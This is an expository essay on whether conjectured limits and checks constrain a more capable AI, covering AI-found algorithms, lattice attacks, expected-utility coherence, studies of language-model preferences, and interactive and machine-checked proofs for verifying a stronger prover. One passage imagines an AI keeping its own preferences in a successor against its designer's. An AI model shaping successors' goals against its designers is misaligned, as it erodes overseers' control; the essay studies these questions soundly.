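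At 65,536 variables, the new algorithm is no better than trying every possibility. It beats 1.307^n only once the factor in the middle column falls below log 1.307, or about 0.386, which happens near n = 2^560, or about 4 × 10^168 variables. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so nobody will ever write down such a formula.

The actual constants push the crossover points much higher. Majdoddin estimates that Anthropic's algorithm, as published, overtakes the best earlier ones for general 3-SAT at about 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables, and reduces this to 2^(8.6 × 10^9) with various improvements. The main version of OpenAI's algorithm does no better than exhaustive search below 2^(1.09 × 10^10) variables. The lowest of these published figures, about 2^420 clauses, is for the special case of counting solutions when a formula has as many clauses as variables. These estimates leave out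 some smaller costs, so the true crossover points are higher.

A conjectured limit can therefore be disproved as a general law and still hold, as far as the known algorithms go, at every input size anyone will meet. Majdoddin proved that no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can help with general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. But OpenAI's algorithm is already outside that class, and a more capable AI might find another outside it that is useful at ordinary sizes.

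Even if ETH had been true, it would not have ruled out a fast algorithm for formulas of practical size. With c = 0.001, for example, it would have allowed an algorithm to solve every 10,000-variable formula in about a thousand (2^10) steps. Anyone who relied on ETH to keep a particular task out of reach of a superintelligence was also relying on a guess about c.

### What researchers assume now

Brunner and colleagues propose returning to an older, more cautious conjecture, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt suggested in 1990 and which is now called the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH). It states that for every ε > 0, no algorithm can decide the satisfiability of every formula of length L, with clauses of any length, within 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps. For 3-SAT, Brunner and colleagues proved that SH is equivalent to the same claim with the number of variables, n, in place of L.

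The new algorithms don't contradict this. For ε = 0.01 and n = 2^1000, an algorithm would have to reduce the exponent to n^0.99, which is n/1024, to do so. Even with a hidden constant of 1, the new ones reduce it only to about n/3, and the gap widens as n grows.

Most of the old results survive with slightly weaker exponents. One concerns finding a round trip that visits every town exactly once on a map of n towns whose roads never cross. ETH ruled out any algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than √n, while SH rules out only exponents of n^0.49 or n to any other fixed power below one half. Brunner and colleagues contrast the survival of these results with *WIRED*, which called decades of computer science research "irrelevant" in a headline.

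SH is less useful where the old result depended on a logarithm. Suppose someone wants to choose one player from each of k teams, each with k players, who all get along. ETH ruled out algorithms whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than k log k, but SH doesn't rule out an exponent proportional to k. Stefan Szeider has proposed adopting the old limit for this problem as a separate hypothesis.

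SH may also be false, and Brunner and colleagues list weaker hypotheses to use if it fails. The list ends with the question of whether P equals NP. P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in time at most a fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution that quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for everything in NP. 3-SAT is NP-hard, so P = NP if and only if 3-SAT has such an algorithm. The new algorithms are far too slow to qualify.

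ETH implies SH, and SH implies that P and NP differ. A claim can't be less probable than another claim that implies it, so P ≠ NP is the safest of the three, though also the least informative. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation of ETH, then raised it to 96% when Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP in November. These small changes are reasonable, because an algorithm that needs 2^560 variables to be useful is weak evidence that a truly fast one exists.

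Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, warn that bank transactions and nuclear secrets are at risk if AI solves P versus NP. Only a proof that P = NP could break the codes that protect them, and only if it led to an algorithm that is fast at the key sizes people use. A proof that P ≠ NP would not make any code safe, because it concerns the hardest cases of a problem, whereas a code has to be hard to break for almost every key.

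### Limits that AI strengthened

Three weeks before refuting ETH, OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many problems are harder than anyone had established. Subhash Khot proposed the conjecture in 2002, and it concerns puzzles like this one. Some friends have a list of statements such as "Ann's clock is three hours ahead of Bob's", and want to set their clocks so that as many as possible are true. If all the statements can be true together, this is easy, because they can set Ann's clock to any hour and work out the rest. If a few statements are wrong, the errors spread from clock to clock. The conjecture implies that for any small ε, if the clocks have enough hours, it is NP-hard to tell a list in which at least a fraction 1 − ε of the statements can be true together from one in which at most a fraction ε can.

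Suppose a teacher wants to divide a class between two rooms so as to separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a fast method that on average separates at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best division. Khot and three colleagues later showed that, if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard. Aaronson notes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the conjecture has similar consequences for many other optimization problems.

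These limits now depend on one conjecture, P ≠ NP, instead of two. If it is true, no superintelligence will find a fast method that always does better than 87.8%, and if it is false, there is a fast method that finds the best division every time.

Experts were bad at predicting when the proof would come. Gasarch (2026) recalls in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that he first expected it by 2011 and later by 2026. In January 2026 he thought it would take another 10 to 20 years.

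Experts can also be wrong in thinking that a limit doesn't exist. The usual way of multiplying two n × n tables of numbers takes about n³ steps. Volker Strassen reduced this to about n^2.81 in the 1960s, and many researchers came to believe that the exponent could be brought as close to 2 as one liked. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues' "extreme confidence" in this. In November OpenAI proved that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4, so a more capable agent found a limit that these researchers thought didn't exist. For tables with a million rows, n^(9/4) is about 32 times n².

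Some results of autumn 2026 supported conjectured limits and others refuted them, as one would expect if AI is good at finding out whether conjectures are true. But the published results aren't a fair sample. Aaronson is "virtually certain" that AI companies are holding back at least one major result that bears on cryptography. A company has more reason to withhold an algorithm that breaks codes than a proof that none exists, so the published results may understate how many limits have been refuted.

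### Two attacks on lattice cryptography

Large quantum computers would break much of the encryption in use today, so governments and companies are moving to codes based on lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. The codes depend on the conjecture that certain problems, such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position, are hard even for a quantum computer. Many of the codes use structured lattices, whose extra symmetry makes the keys shorter but might also help an attacker.

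On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by one of its models, that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. One example of a quasi-polynomial running time is 2^((log n)²), which for n = 1,024 is 2^100 steps, compared with 2^1024 for a running time of 2^n and 2^20 for n². The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack does not break the American standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The group expects the attack to improve but still advises moving to the new standards. Three other papers Anthropic published the same day support the security of some lattice systems.

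By contrast, an earlier attack still takes exponential time but greatly reduces the work required. Anthropic released it in July as a method for recovering keys in HAWK, a proposed digital signature system. Cryptography Engineering (2026) explains that the attack roughly halves the number of bits of security. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the estimated work for the smallest version, HAWK-256, fell from 2^64 to 2^38 steps. At a billion steps a second, that is a drop from about 585 years to less than five minutes. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, and nobody had yet deployed HAWK.

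With ETH, the general law failed, but no practical task became easier. The attack on HAWK still takes exponential time, yet a key that should have lasted for centuries no longer protects anything. Someone who relies on a conjecture needs to know how much work the best attack takes at the problem size they use, and how much margin they have if the attack improves. Someone who can't accept any of this risk can use a one-time pad, which doesn't depend on a conjecture.

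### What the tenth century got wrong

The historical argument, that the tenth century couldn't contain the twentieth, is right that many supposed limits fell, but some kinds fell much more often than others.

People have often been wrong about what engineers can build. In 1901 the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that a flying machine able to carry a person would need some new metal or unknown force. The Wright brothers flew two years later. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard, by his own account, thought of the nuclear chain reaction within a day. Optimists have been wrong too. Homi Bhabha, who led India's atomic programme, predicted in 1955 that people would control fusion within two decades. A claim that nobody could ever build something therefore deserves little confidence unless an argument from physics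 supports it, and the castle builder's defences depended on beliefs of this sort.

The record of conjectures is mixed. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that no fifth power is the sum of fewer than five others. In 1966 a computer search found that

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

But late in the tenth century the Persian astronomer al-Khujandi claimed that the sum of two positive whole-number cubes is never a cube. Although his proof was faulty, the claim was true, so no twentieth-century computer could have found an exception. People who argue from history tend to remember failed conjectures like Euler's rather than true ones like al-Khujandi's, which makes limits look more fragile than they are.

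Testing many examples doesn't settle a conjecture either. A standard formula for estimating the number of primes below a given number overestimates in every case anyone has calculated. In 1914 John Littlewood proved that it sometimes underestimates, and the first such case is probably near 10^316. The general claim is false but holds at every size people are likely to meet, and ETH could fail in the same way. A conjecture deserves more confidence if it claims less, if people have reasons for it beyond failed attempts to refute it, and if a slight failure would do no harm.

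Physical theories usually fail outside the range in which people have tested them. Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's, but engineers still use Newton's to design bridges. A well-established theory deserves great confidence within its tested range, though its failures elsewhere can matter a lot. For example, chemists had found that mass stays the same in every reaction they could measure, but a kilogram of uranium loses about a gram when it undergoes fission, and the energy released can destroy a city.

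Theorems, such as Euclid's about prime numbers, have by far the best record, but a supposed proof can be wrong, and a theorem may not apply where people assume it does. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found a gap in it, although the result was true. In 1932 von Neumann published a proof that many physicists took to show that no deeper theory could remove the randomness from quantum mechanics. David Bohm constructed such a theory in 1952. It didn't contradict von Neumann's theorem, because von Neumann had assumed something that a deeper theory need not satisfy.

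Most practical limits rest on several kinds of claim. Trusting a message encrypted with ML-KEM, for example, requires believing a theorem (that breaking the code would mean solving a certain lattice problem), a conjecture (that the problem is hard), and an engineering claim (that the device doesn't leak the key). If someone gives these probabilities of 99%, 90% and 80%, and treats them as independent, the message has about a 71% chance of being safe. Being certain of the theorem would raise that by less than one percentage point, while being certain that the device doesn't leak would raise it to 89%.

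## Checking whether the axioms of rational choice apply

The claim that any sufficiently smart agent will maximize expected utility also combines a theorem with less certain claims. It is an unusual argument from the cognitive gap because it implies that an existing human framework will describe a smarter agent better than it describes us. If that is right, people could predict something about a superintelligence's choices without being able to follow its reasoning.

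### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

In the 1940s von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that a utility function can represent an agent's preferences between lotteries if those preferences satisfy four axioms. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome.

| Axiom | What it requires | Someone who violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any X and Y, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent | Cannot rank a career in law against one in music |
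| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | Prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea |
| Independence | If the agent prefers X to Y, it prefers a chance of X (and otherwise Z) to the same chance of Y (and otherwise Z) | Prefers tea to coffee, but coffee to tea if a coin toss may replace either with juice |
| Continuity | If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse | Prefers £2 to £1, but would not accept any risk of death, however small, for the extra pound |

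According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that, for any lotteries X and Y, the agent prefers X to Y exactly when X has the higher expected utility.

For example, suppose a traveller prefers a beach holiday to a city break, and a city break to staying at home. We can give the beach a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. If the traveller is indifferent between a guaranteed city break and a 70% chance of the beach (otherwise home), the city break has a utility of 0.7. Now someone offers the traveller a 50% chance of the city break (otherwise home). By independence, we can replace the city break with the equivalent gamble, which gives a 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% chance of the beach. The traveller should therefore prefer a 40% chance of the beach to this offer.

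The theorem covers any agent that satisfies the axioms, however intelligent it is. It is uncertain whether being smart leads an agent to satisfy them.

### Money pumps and Dutch books

The usual reason for expecting this is that an agent who violates the axioms can lose money for nothing. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson imagines a professor in 1955 choosing among three contracts: A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because a more prestigious post is worth a small pay cut, but prefers C to A because it pays so much more.

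The professor starts with contract A and pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The professor now has contract A again and is $60 poorer, and the dean can start again. Such a sequence of trades is called a money pump.

A professor who knows there will be exactly three offers can avoid this by reasoning backwards. Since the professor would accept the third offer, accepting the second would mean ending up with A after paying $60 in total. So the professor stops at C, having paid $20 for a better contract than the original.

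But Gustafsson has a version that works even on people with foresight. The dean first offers to go away for $20 and leave the professor with A. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer to exchange A for B, and if that is refused too, A for C. The professor would accept C at the end, and would therefore accept B before that, so refusing to pay leads to B. The professor pays because they prefer A to B even at a cost of $20, although they could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

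A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss for someone with incoherent probabilities. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 60% chance that it won't. They will pay £6 for a ticket worth £10 if it rains, and £6 for a ticket worth £10 if it stays dry. They have then spent £12 and will get back £10 whatever the weather. If both probabilities were 40%, they would sell the same two tickets for £8 in total and have to pay out £10. They avoid a sure loss only if the two probabilities add up to 100%.

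In 2007 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro used such vulnerabilities to argue that self-improving AI will come to maximize expected utility, because a system that notices it is losing resources for nothing has a reason to correct the cause. Yudkowsky argues more cautiously that if people can work out that an agent will make a self-defeating choice, a process strong enough at improving the agent should already have removed the flaw. He concludes that we shouldn't expect to predict any particular incoherence in a highly optimized agent, though it may still have flaws we can't find.

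Both versions need assumptions beyond the theorem. The agent must face bets that exploit its preferences, care about what it loses, and be able to find a remedy, and that remedy must be to satisfy the axioms.

### Does any behaviour count?

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that the conclusion predicts nothing by itself. Consider a robot that does nothing but twitch. We can define a utility function over complete histories of the world:

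U(history) = 1 if the robot twitches at every moment, and 0 otherwise

The robot maximizes this function perfectly. We can construct such a function for any other behaviour by giving a utility of 1 to histories in which the agent behaves that way and 0 to all others. So if we know only that an agent maximizes some utility function, we can't predict whether it will play chess, make money or twitch.

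Even the professor has a suitable utility function if the outcomes include dates. Perhaps the professor likes C best on Monday, B on Tuesday and A on Wednesday, and is happy to pay for the variety. To show that the trades are a mistake, we have to assume that only the contract and the money matter. The professor's choices would then require

U(A) < U(C, −$20) < U(B, −$40) < U(A, −$60)

so the professor would have to prefer the same contract with $60 less. No utility function that values money can satisfy this.

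The theorem does make predictions, then, once we restrict what the agent can care about. Gustafsson does this by treating two outcomes as the same if it would be irrational to prefer one to the other. But that is a judgement about which preferences are reasonable, and to predict an unfamiliar AI we need evidence about its actual preferences. For example, the twitching robot would never stop twitching to gather resources, so the forecast that capable agents will seek resources also needs a premise about their goals. Shah's objection still allows that AI may pursue goals for other reasons, for instance because people build it to.

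### An agent that cannot rank its options

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), disputes the inference that an agent that avoids losses must satisfy the axioms. In the broad sense, a coherence theorem states that an agent whose choices break certain axioms can be exploited or cannot be described as maximizing expected utility. Thornley's title uses a narrower sense, in which a coherence theorem states that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid sure losses. No such theorem exists. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't address exploitation, and Dutch book theorems restrict only an agent's beliefs. Money-pump arguments are meant to fill the gap, but they need extra assumptions.

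Completeness is the axiom most open to doubt. An agent with no preference between two options may be indifferent or unable to rank them. We can tell which by improving one option slightly. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose the first if we add a dollar to it. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album probably still can't choose when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap.

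Let A be the egg with a dollar, A-minus the egg alone, and B the album. A collector prefers A to A-minus but cannot rank either against B. No utility function can represent this. If a higher number means a preference, options the collector cannot rank must have equal numbers, so U(A) = U(B) = U(A-minus). But the collector prefers A to A-minus, which requires U(A) > U(A-minus).

Suppose the collector has A, and a dealer offers to exchange it for B and then to exchange B for A-minus. The collector's preferences allow both trades, but accepting both leaves the collector a dollar poorer with nothing gained. The collector can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. After trading A for B, the collector refuses A-minus and keeps B, the album. This doesn't go against the collector's preferences, because the collector doesn't prefer A-minus to B.

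Thornley shows that the rule protects an agent from every money pump for completeness. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive, and it knows in advance what trades it will face and can reason backwards, the rule also never requires it to act against its preferences. An agent can therefore avoid these losses without maximizing expected utility. The other axioms lose support too, because Gustafsson's arguments for them assume completeness.

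### Replies and the cost of the rule

Gustafsson holds that a rational choice should depend only on the options that remain. Once the collector has given up A, it is a sunk cost, like the price of a concert ticket already bought. Two collectors with the same tastes who are choosing between the album and the plain egg should therefore be free to make the same choices, even if only one of them earlier turned down the egg with a dollar.

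From this and some further principles, Gustafsson builds a money pump that works on a cautious agent with incomplete preferences. A collector who has the egg gets these offers in order, and accepting one ends the sequence:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Exchange the egg for the album.
4. Exchange the egg for the album and pay $1.

The collector can't rank the last offer against keeping the egg, so might accept it. That would be worse than accepting the third offer, so a cautious collector accepts the third. But the collector can't rank the album against the egg with $2 gone, so might accept the second offer. To avoid that risk, the collector pays $1 at the start, although refusing all four offers would have cost nothing.

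Thornley's rule also defeats this scheme. A collector who has refused to pay $1 will not pay $2, and one who has refused the album will not pay $1 for it. The collector can safely refuse everything. So the disagreement is about whether an agent can rely on itself to follow such a rule. People often break their resolutions, but a programmer can write the rule into a machine. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, and a correct principle of rationality may still fail to predict what an AI will do.

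The rule has drawbacks. The agent has to remember everything it has turned down, and surprises can leave it with no permitted option. If the album burns and the dealer offers the plain egg or nothing, the collector has to break the rule, because both are worse than the egg with a dollar that they turned down. The rule also removes some of the collector's freedom. A collector who has given up A for B will always keep B when someone offers A-minus, just as if they preferred B. After many such choices, the collector may be hard to distinguish from someone with complete preferences.

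### Whether avoiding exploitation is worth it

An AI might keep violating the axioms even if every violation could be exploited. The philosopher Adam Bales argues in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2025) that removing violations has smaller benefits and larger drawbacks than it seems to.

Violating the axioms harms an AI only if someone exploits the violation. That person would have to know the AI's preferences, want to exploit them, and have the right goods to trade. Satisfying the axioms also doesn't protect an AI from fraud, threats or a better-informed trader. An AI company might gain more from teaching its system about the stock market than from removing a cycle in its preferences.

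Successful organisations tolerate such cycles. Suppose a company's three directors rank possible sites for a factory as follows:

- Director 1: Hull, Leeds, York
- Director 2: Leeds, York, Hull
- Director 3: York, Hull, Leeds

The board prefers Hull to Leeds, Leeds to York, and York to Hull, each by two votes to one. Boards still vote by majority, presumably because dishonest deans are rare and voting has other advantages.

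An agent may also have a reason to keep its cyclic preferences. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing a successor with transitive preferences. The successor has to lack one of these preferences, and might prefer A to C instead. It would then spend resources on getting A instead of C, even though its designer prefers C to A.

Continuity has a separate problem because, as both Bales and Gustafsson acknowledge, nobody has found a true money pump for it. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid any chance of a disaster, however small. That may be a bad bargain, but it isn't a true money pump, because the agent gets a lower risk of disaster in return.

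Bales concludes that the pressure to avoid exploitation will probably make advanced AI more like an expected utility maximizer, especially in situations it often encounters. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that nobody knows how strong this pressure is, and that an agent's attempts to make its preferences consistent may fail. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, and prefers oranges to pears and pears to apples. It notices that it treats oranges inconsistently and decides to value them the same as pears. It now prefers apples to bananas, bananas to oranges, and pears to apples, so its preferences still form a cycle.

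### A standard that a computer can meet

Some incoherence is unavoidable, because no computer can work out every logical consequence of what it believes. A perfectly coherent agent would have to give a probability of 0 or 1 to the statement that the 10^30th decimal digit of π is 7. Anyone who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly say 10%, and would lose money betting against a bookmaker who had calculated it. Gödel's work implies that no program can give coherent probabilities to all statements of arithmetic while remaining certain of the usual axioms.

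In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a weaker standard. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. The reasoner sets new prices every day as it proves more theorems, and traders, which are programs that run reasonably fast, buy and sell at those prices. A trader exploits the reasoner if, under the outcomes that the proofs so far leave open, the trader's losses could never exceed some fixed amount but its gains could grow without limit. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no such trader can exploit.

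Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can meet this standard. Their algorithm simulates more and more traders, limits what each can lose, and finds prices at which the traders together have almost nothing to gain. If no fast program can find a pattern in distant digits of π, the algorithm's price for a share in "this digit is 7" approaches 10 cents. The algorithm also learns to give high prices to many provable statements long before it finds the proofs.

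The logical induction algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantee holds only in the long run, so a logical inductor may lose a lot of money first. The standard also covers only beliefs, not preferences. But it replaces an impossible requirement, that nobody can ever win a sure bet against the agent, with one that depends on how much computing the opponent can do. A trader with enough extra time might still exploit a logical inductor. Similarly, a superintelligence could have no weakness that people can find and still lose to a more capable AI.

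### Do language models become more coherent?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether the preferences of language models become more coherent as the models improve. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They fitted each model's answers with a formula that gives every outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

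P(model chooses x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here Φ converts the difference in utility into a probability. If x and y have the same average, each wins half the time.

The larger the model, the better the formula predicted its choices. The largest models had cyclic preferences in fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes, compared with 25% for choosing by coin toss for each pair. Their utilities for lotteries were also closer to the expected utility of the prizes. On open-ended questions, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

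These models only stated preferences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out, or at least begin, the tasks they chose. When the models chose which of two questions to answer, more capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences, with a correlation of −0.67. Some of this correlation came from weak models that tended to pick the option in a particular position. Without the six most biased models, it was −0.60. For professional tasks, the correlation weakened to −0.25 after a similar exclusion, which could easily be due to chance.

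The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Incoherent Values* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026). They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They then had models compare every version with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. If a model prefers one version to an unrelated outcome, it should be at least as likely to prefer a better version to the same outcome. On average, only 59.5% of the seven-version sequences passed this test. Yet when the models compared two versions directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time, so they usually recognized the right order.

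Larger models were not always more coherent. With reasoning turned off, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 passed 25.3% of the time, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Reasoning before answering raised these figures to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) also found that models satisfied the four axioms more often when they reasoned first. But in Ajayi and colleagues' test, reasoning lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%.

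This test is strict, since a single small dip fails the whole sequence, and most sequences did rise overall. But it also passes a model that chooses the unrelated outcome every time, because that model's score never falls. The results therefore show that a model can have few cycles among fixed options and still respond inconsistently when the options change slightly, but they don't refute the finding that larger models have fewer cycles.

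Other tests found the same mixture. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked 12 models to choose between investments with different expected returns and risks. The models' rankings were almost perfectly transitive. But how strongly a model preferred one of two investments could change when the list was reordered or when a third investment, clearly worse than one of the two, was added. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), none of six models gave numerical answers that fitted a single utility function across all the tests, and different ways of asking sometimes reversed which offer a model preferred. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends treating such tests as diagnostics of a trained system, because the results vary with the prompt, the model and its version.

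All of these studies tested models older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. They also compared models that differ in both training and ability, so even a clear trend would not show that intelligence itself produces coherence.

Coherent choices also don't show that a model cares about getting what it chooses. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and correctly predicted 94.4% of further choices. They then gave the models writing tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work was the best. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt instead urged the model to do well, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, so the models could have done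 better work. Even a utility function that predicts a model's choices this well is therefore weak evidence that the model would make any effort to avoid losses.

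## Asking whether the weaker party can check

People who can't predict how a smarter agent will reason may still be able to check its answers. Those who argue from a cognitive gap often assume that anyone who couldn't have found an answer can't judge it either. Complexity theorists treat finding an answer and checking it as separate abilities. They study a powerful party, the prover, that offers an answer with evidence, and a weaker party, the verifier, that checks it.

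### Certificates

In 1876 the mathematician Édouard Lucas proved that 2^67 − 1 isn't prime, but his method didn't reveal any factors. Frank Nelson Cole found them in 1903, reportedly after three years of Sundays:

193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927

Anyone who knows long multiplication can check the two factors in a few minutes. The factors are a certificate, which is evidence that a verifier can check quickly. The check works no matter who found the factors or how, so false factors from a superintelligence would fail it too.

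Every "yes" answer to a problem in NP has a short certificate. For the host with rules about dinner guests, the certificate is a guest list that satisfies all the rules. If no such list exists, there may be no short certificate to show that. Goenka and Jhanwar (2026) point out in *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #3SAT* that no one knows a short certificate for the exact number of lists that satisfy the rules, either. A prover may still be able to convince the host, but the host has to ask questions.

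### Twenty rounds with two graphs

A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are the same if relabelling the points of one produces the other, and that relabelling is a certificate that they are the same. Nobody has found a kind of short certificate that works for every pair of different graphs.

In the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found another way for a prover to show that graphs G and H are different. Each round has three steps:

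1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin and takes G if it lands heads or H if it lands tails.
2. The verifier shuffles the labels at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover answers which graph it came from.

If the graphs are different, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same, any shuffled graph is equally likely to have come from G or H, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess. The chance that it guesses correctly for twenty rounds is

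(1/2)^20 = 1/1,048,576

which is less than one in a million.

As in matching pennies, the guarantee depends on hiding the coin toss from the opponent. A prover that saw the toss could give the right answer every time, even if the graphs were the same. Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed that any problem with an interactive proof also has one in which the prover sees each toss after the verifier makes it. Even then, the prover must not be able to predict the next toss.

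### IP = PSPACE

IP is the class of problems for which a prover can convince a verifier in this way, when the verifier can toss coins and the number of steps it takes is at most a fixed power of the input's length. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with its memory limited in the same way, however long it takes. Adi Shamir proved around 1990 that the two classes are the same. A weak verifier can therefore check answers that might take it longer than the age of the universe to find.

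Shamir's proof builds on the sum-check protocol, which reduces a claim about a huge number of cases to one calculation. Suppose the host's only rule is that Ann or Bob must come. Let x be 1 if Ann comes and 0 if she doesn't, and let y do the same for Bob. The expression

g(x, y) = x + y − xy

is 1 if a guest list satisfies the rule and 0 if it doesn't. Adding it up over the four possible lists gives 3, but a dishonest prover claims 4.

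1. The verifier asks for g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) as a function of x. The true answer is x + 1, but its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to only 3. The prover sends 2x + 1 instead, whose values add up to 4.
2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 10, and puts it in place of x. The prover now has to defend the claim that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 21, when it is really 11.
3. The verifier asks for g(10, y) as a function of y. The true answer is 10 − 9y. The prover sends 10 + y, whose values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to 21.
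4. The verifier picks another random number, say 7, and calculates g(10, 7) = −53. The prover's function gives 17, so the verifier rejects the claim.

The prover avoids detection only if the verifier happens to pick a number where the false function and the true one agree. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the chance of this is at most 1/101 in each round. With 100 guests and 400 rules, the verifier runs 100 rounds instead of summing over 2^100 lists. Goenka and Jhanwar give the chance of accepting a false count as at most 3m/p, where m is the number of rules and p is how many numbers the verifier can pick from. If p is just above 2^100, this chance is less than one in 10^27.

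The bound doesn't depend on how clever the prover is. Goenka and Jhanwar showed that the algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis can speed up an honest prover's calculations without changing the verifier's work or the chance of error.

But IP = PSPACE doesn't guarantee that an honest prover can compute its replies, which may take exponential time. The theorem also doesn't cover every well-defined question. Chess on an n × n board, for example, has an interactive proof only if every problem solvable in exponential time is also in PSPACE, which most researchers doubt.

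### Machine-checked proofs

A mathematical proof is also a certificate, but experts may need years to check a long one by hand. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a small program, the kernel, to check each step.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. Reading its 17 million lines at one line every ten seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would take more than 23 years. Andrew Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independently written kernel accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

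In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day after its release. Dozens of people had compiled it without errors, and checkers written in several programming languages had accepted it. Two separate tools confirmed that the proved theorem is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Experts had vetted the wording of that statement.

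A few hours earlier, the Association for Human Mathematics (2026) had objected, in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, that no human could claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician could confirm "with full certainty" that it was correct. The complaint about understanding is fair. Michael Rubinstein has since written a provisional 265-page guide with the help of AI, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026), but a full explanation is still missing. The complaint about certainty is weaker, because handwritten proofs don't offer full certainty either, and this proof could be wrong only if several independent checkers all missed the error. People can therefore trust a proof that they could not have found and don't yet understand.

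They still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, because the kernel can't do this for them. For example, Lean's subtraction for natural numbers gives 0 whenever the true answer would be negative, so the kernel will accept a proof that 3 − 5 = 0. *CausalSmith* (2026), which describes an AI system for research in statistics, lists other ways for a statement to go wrong. A definition may be too narrow, an unproven step may have become an axiom, or the theorem may assume something that is never true, in which case any conclusion can be proved from it. In *EconCSLib* (2026), a project to put economics papers into Lean, errors in matching statements to the papers were the most common problem.

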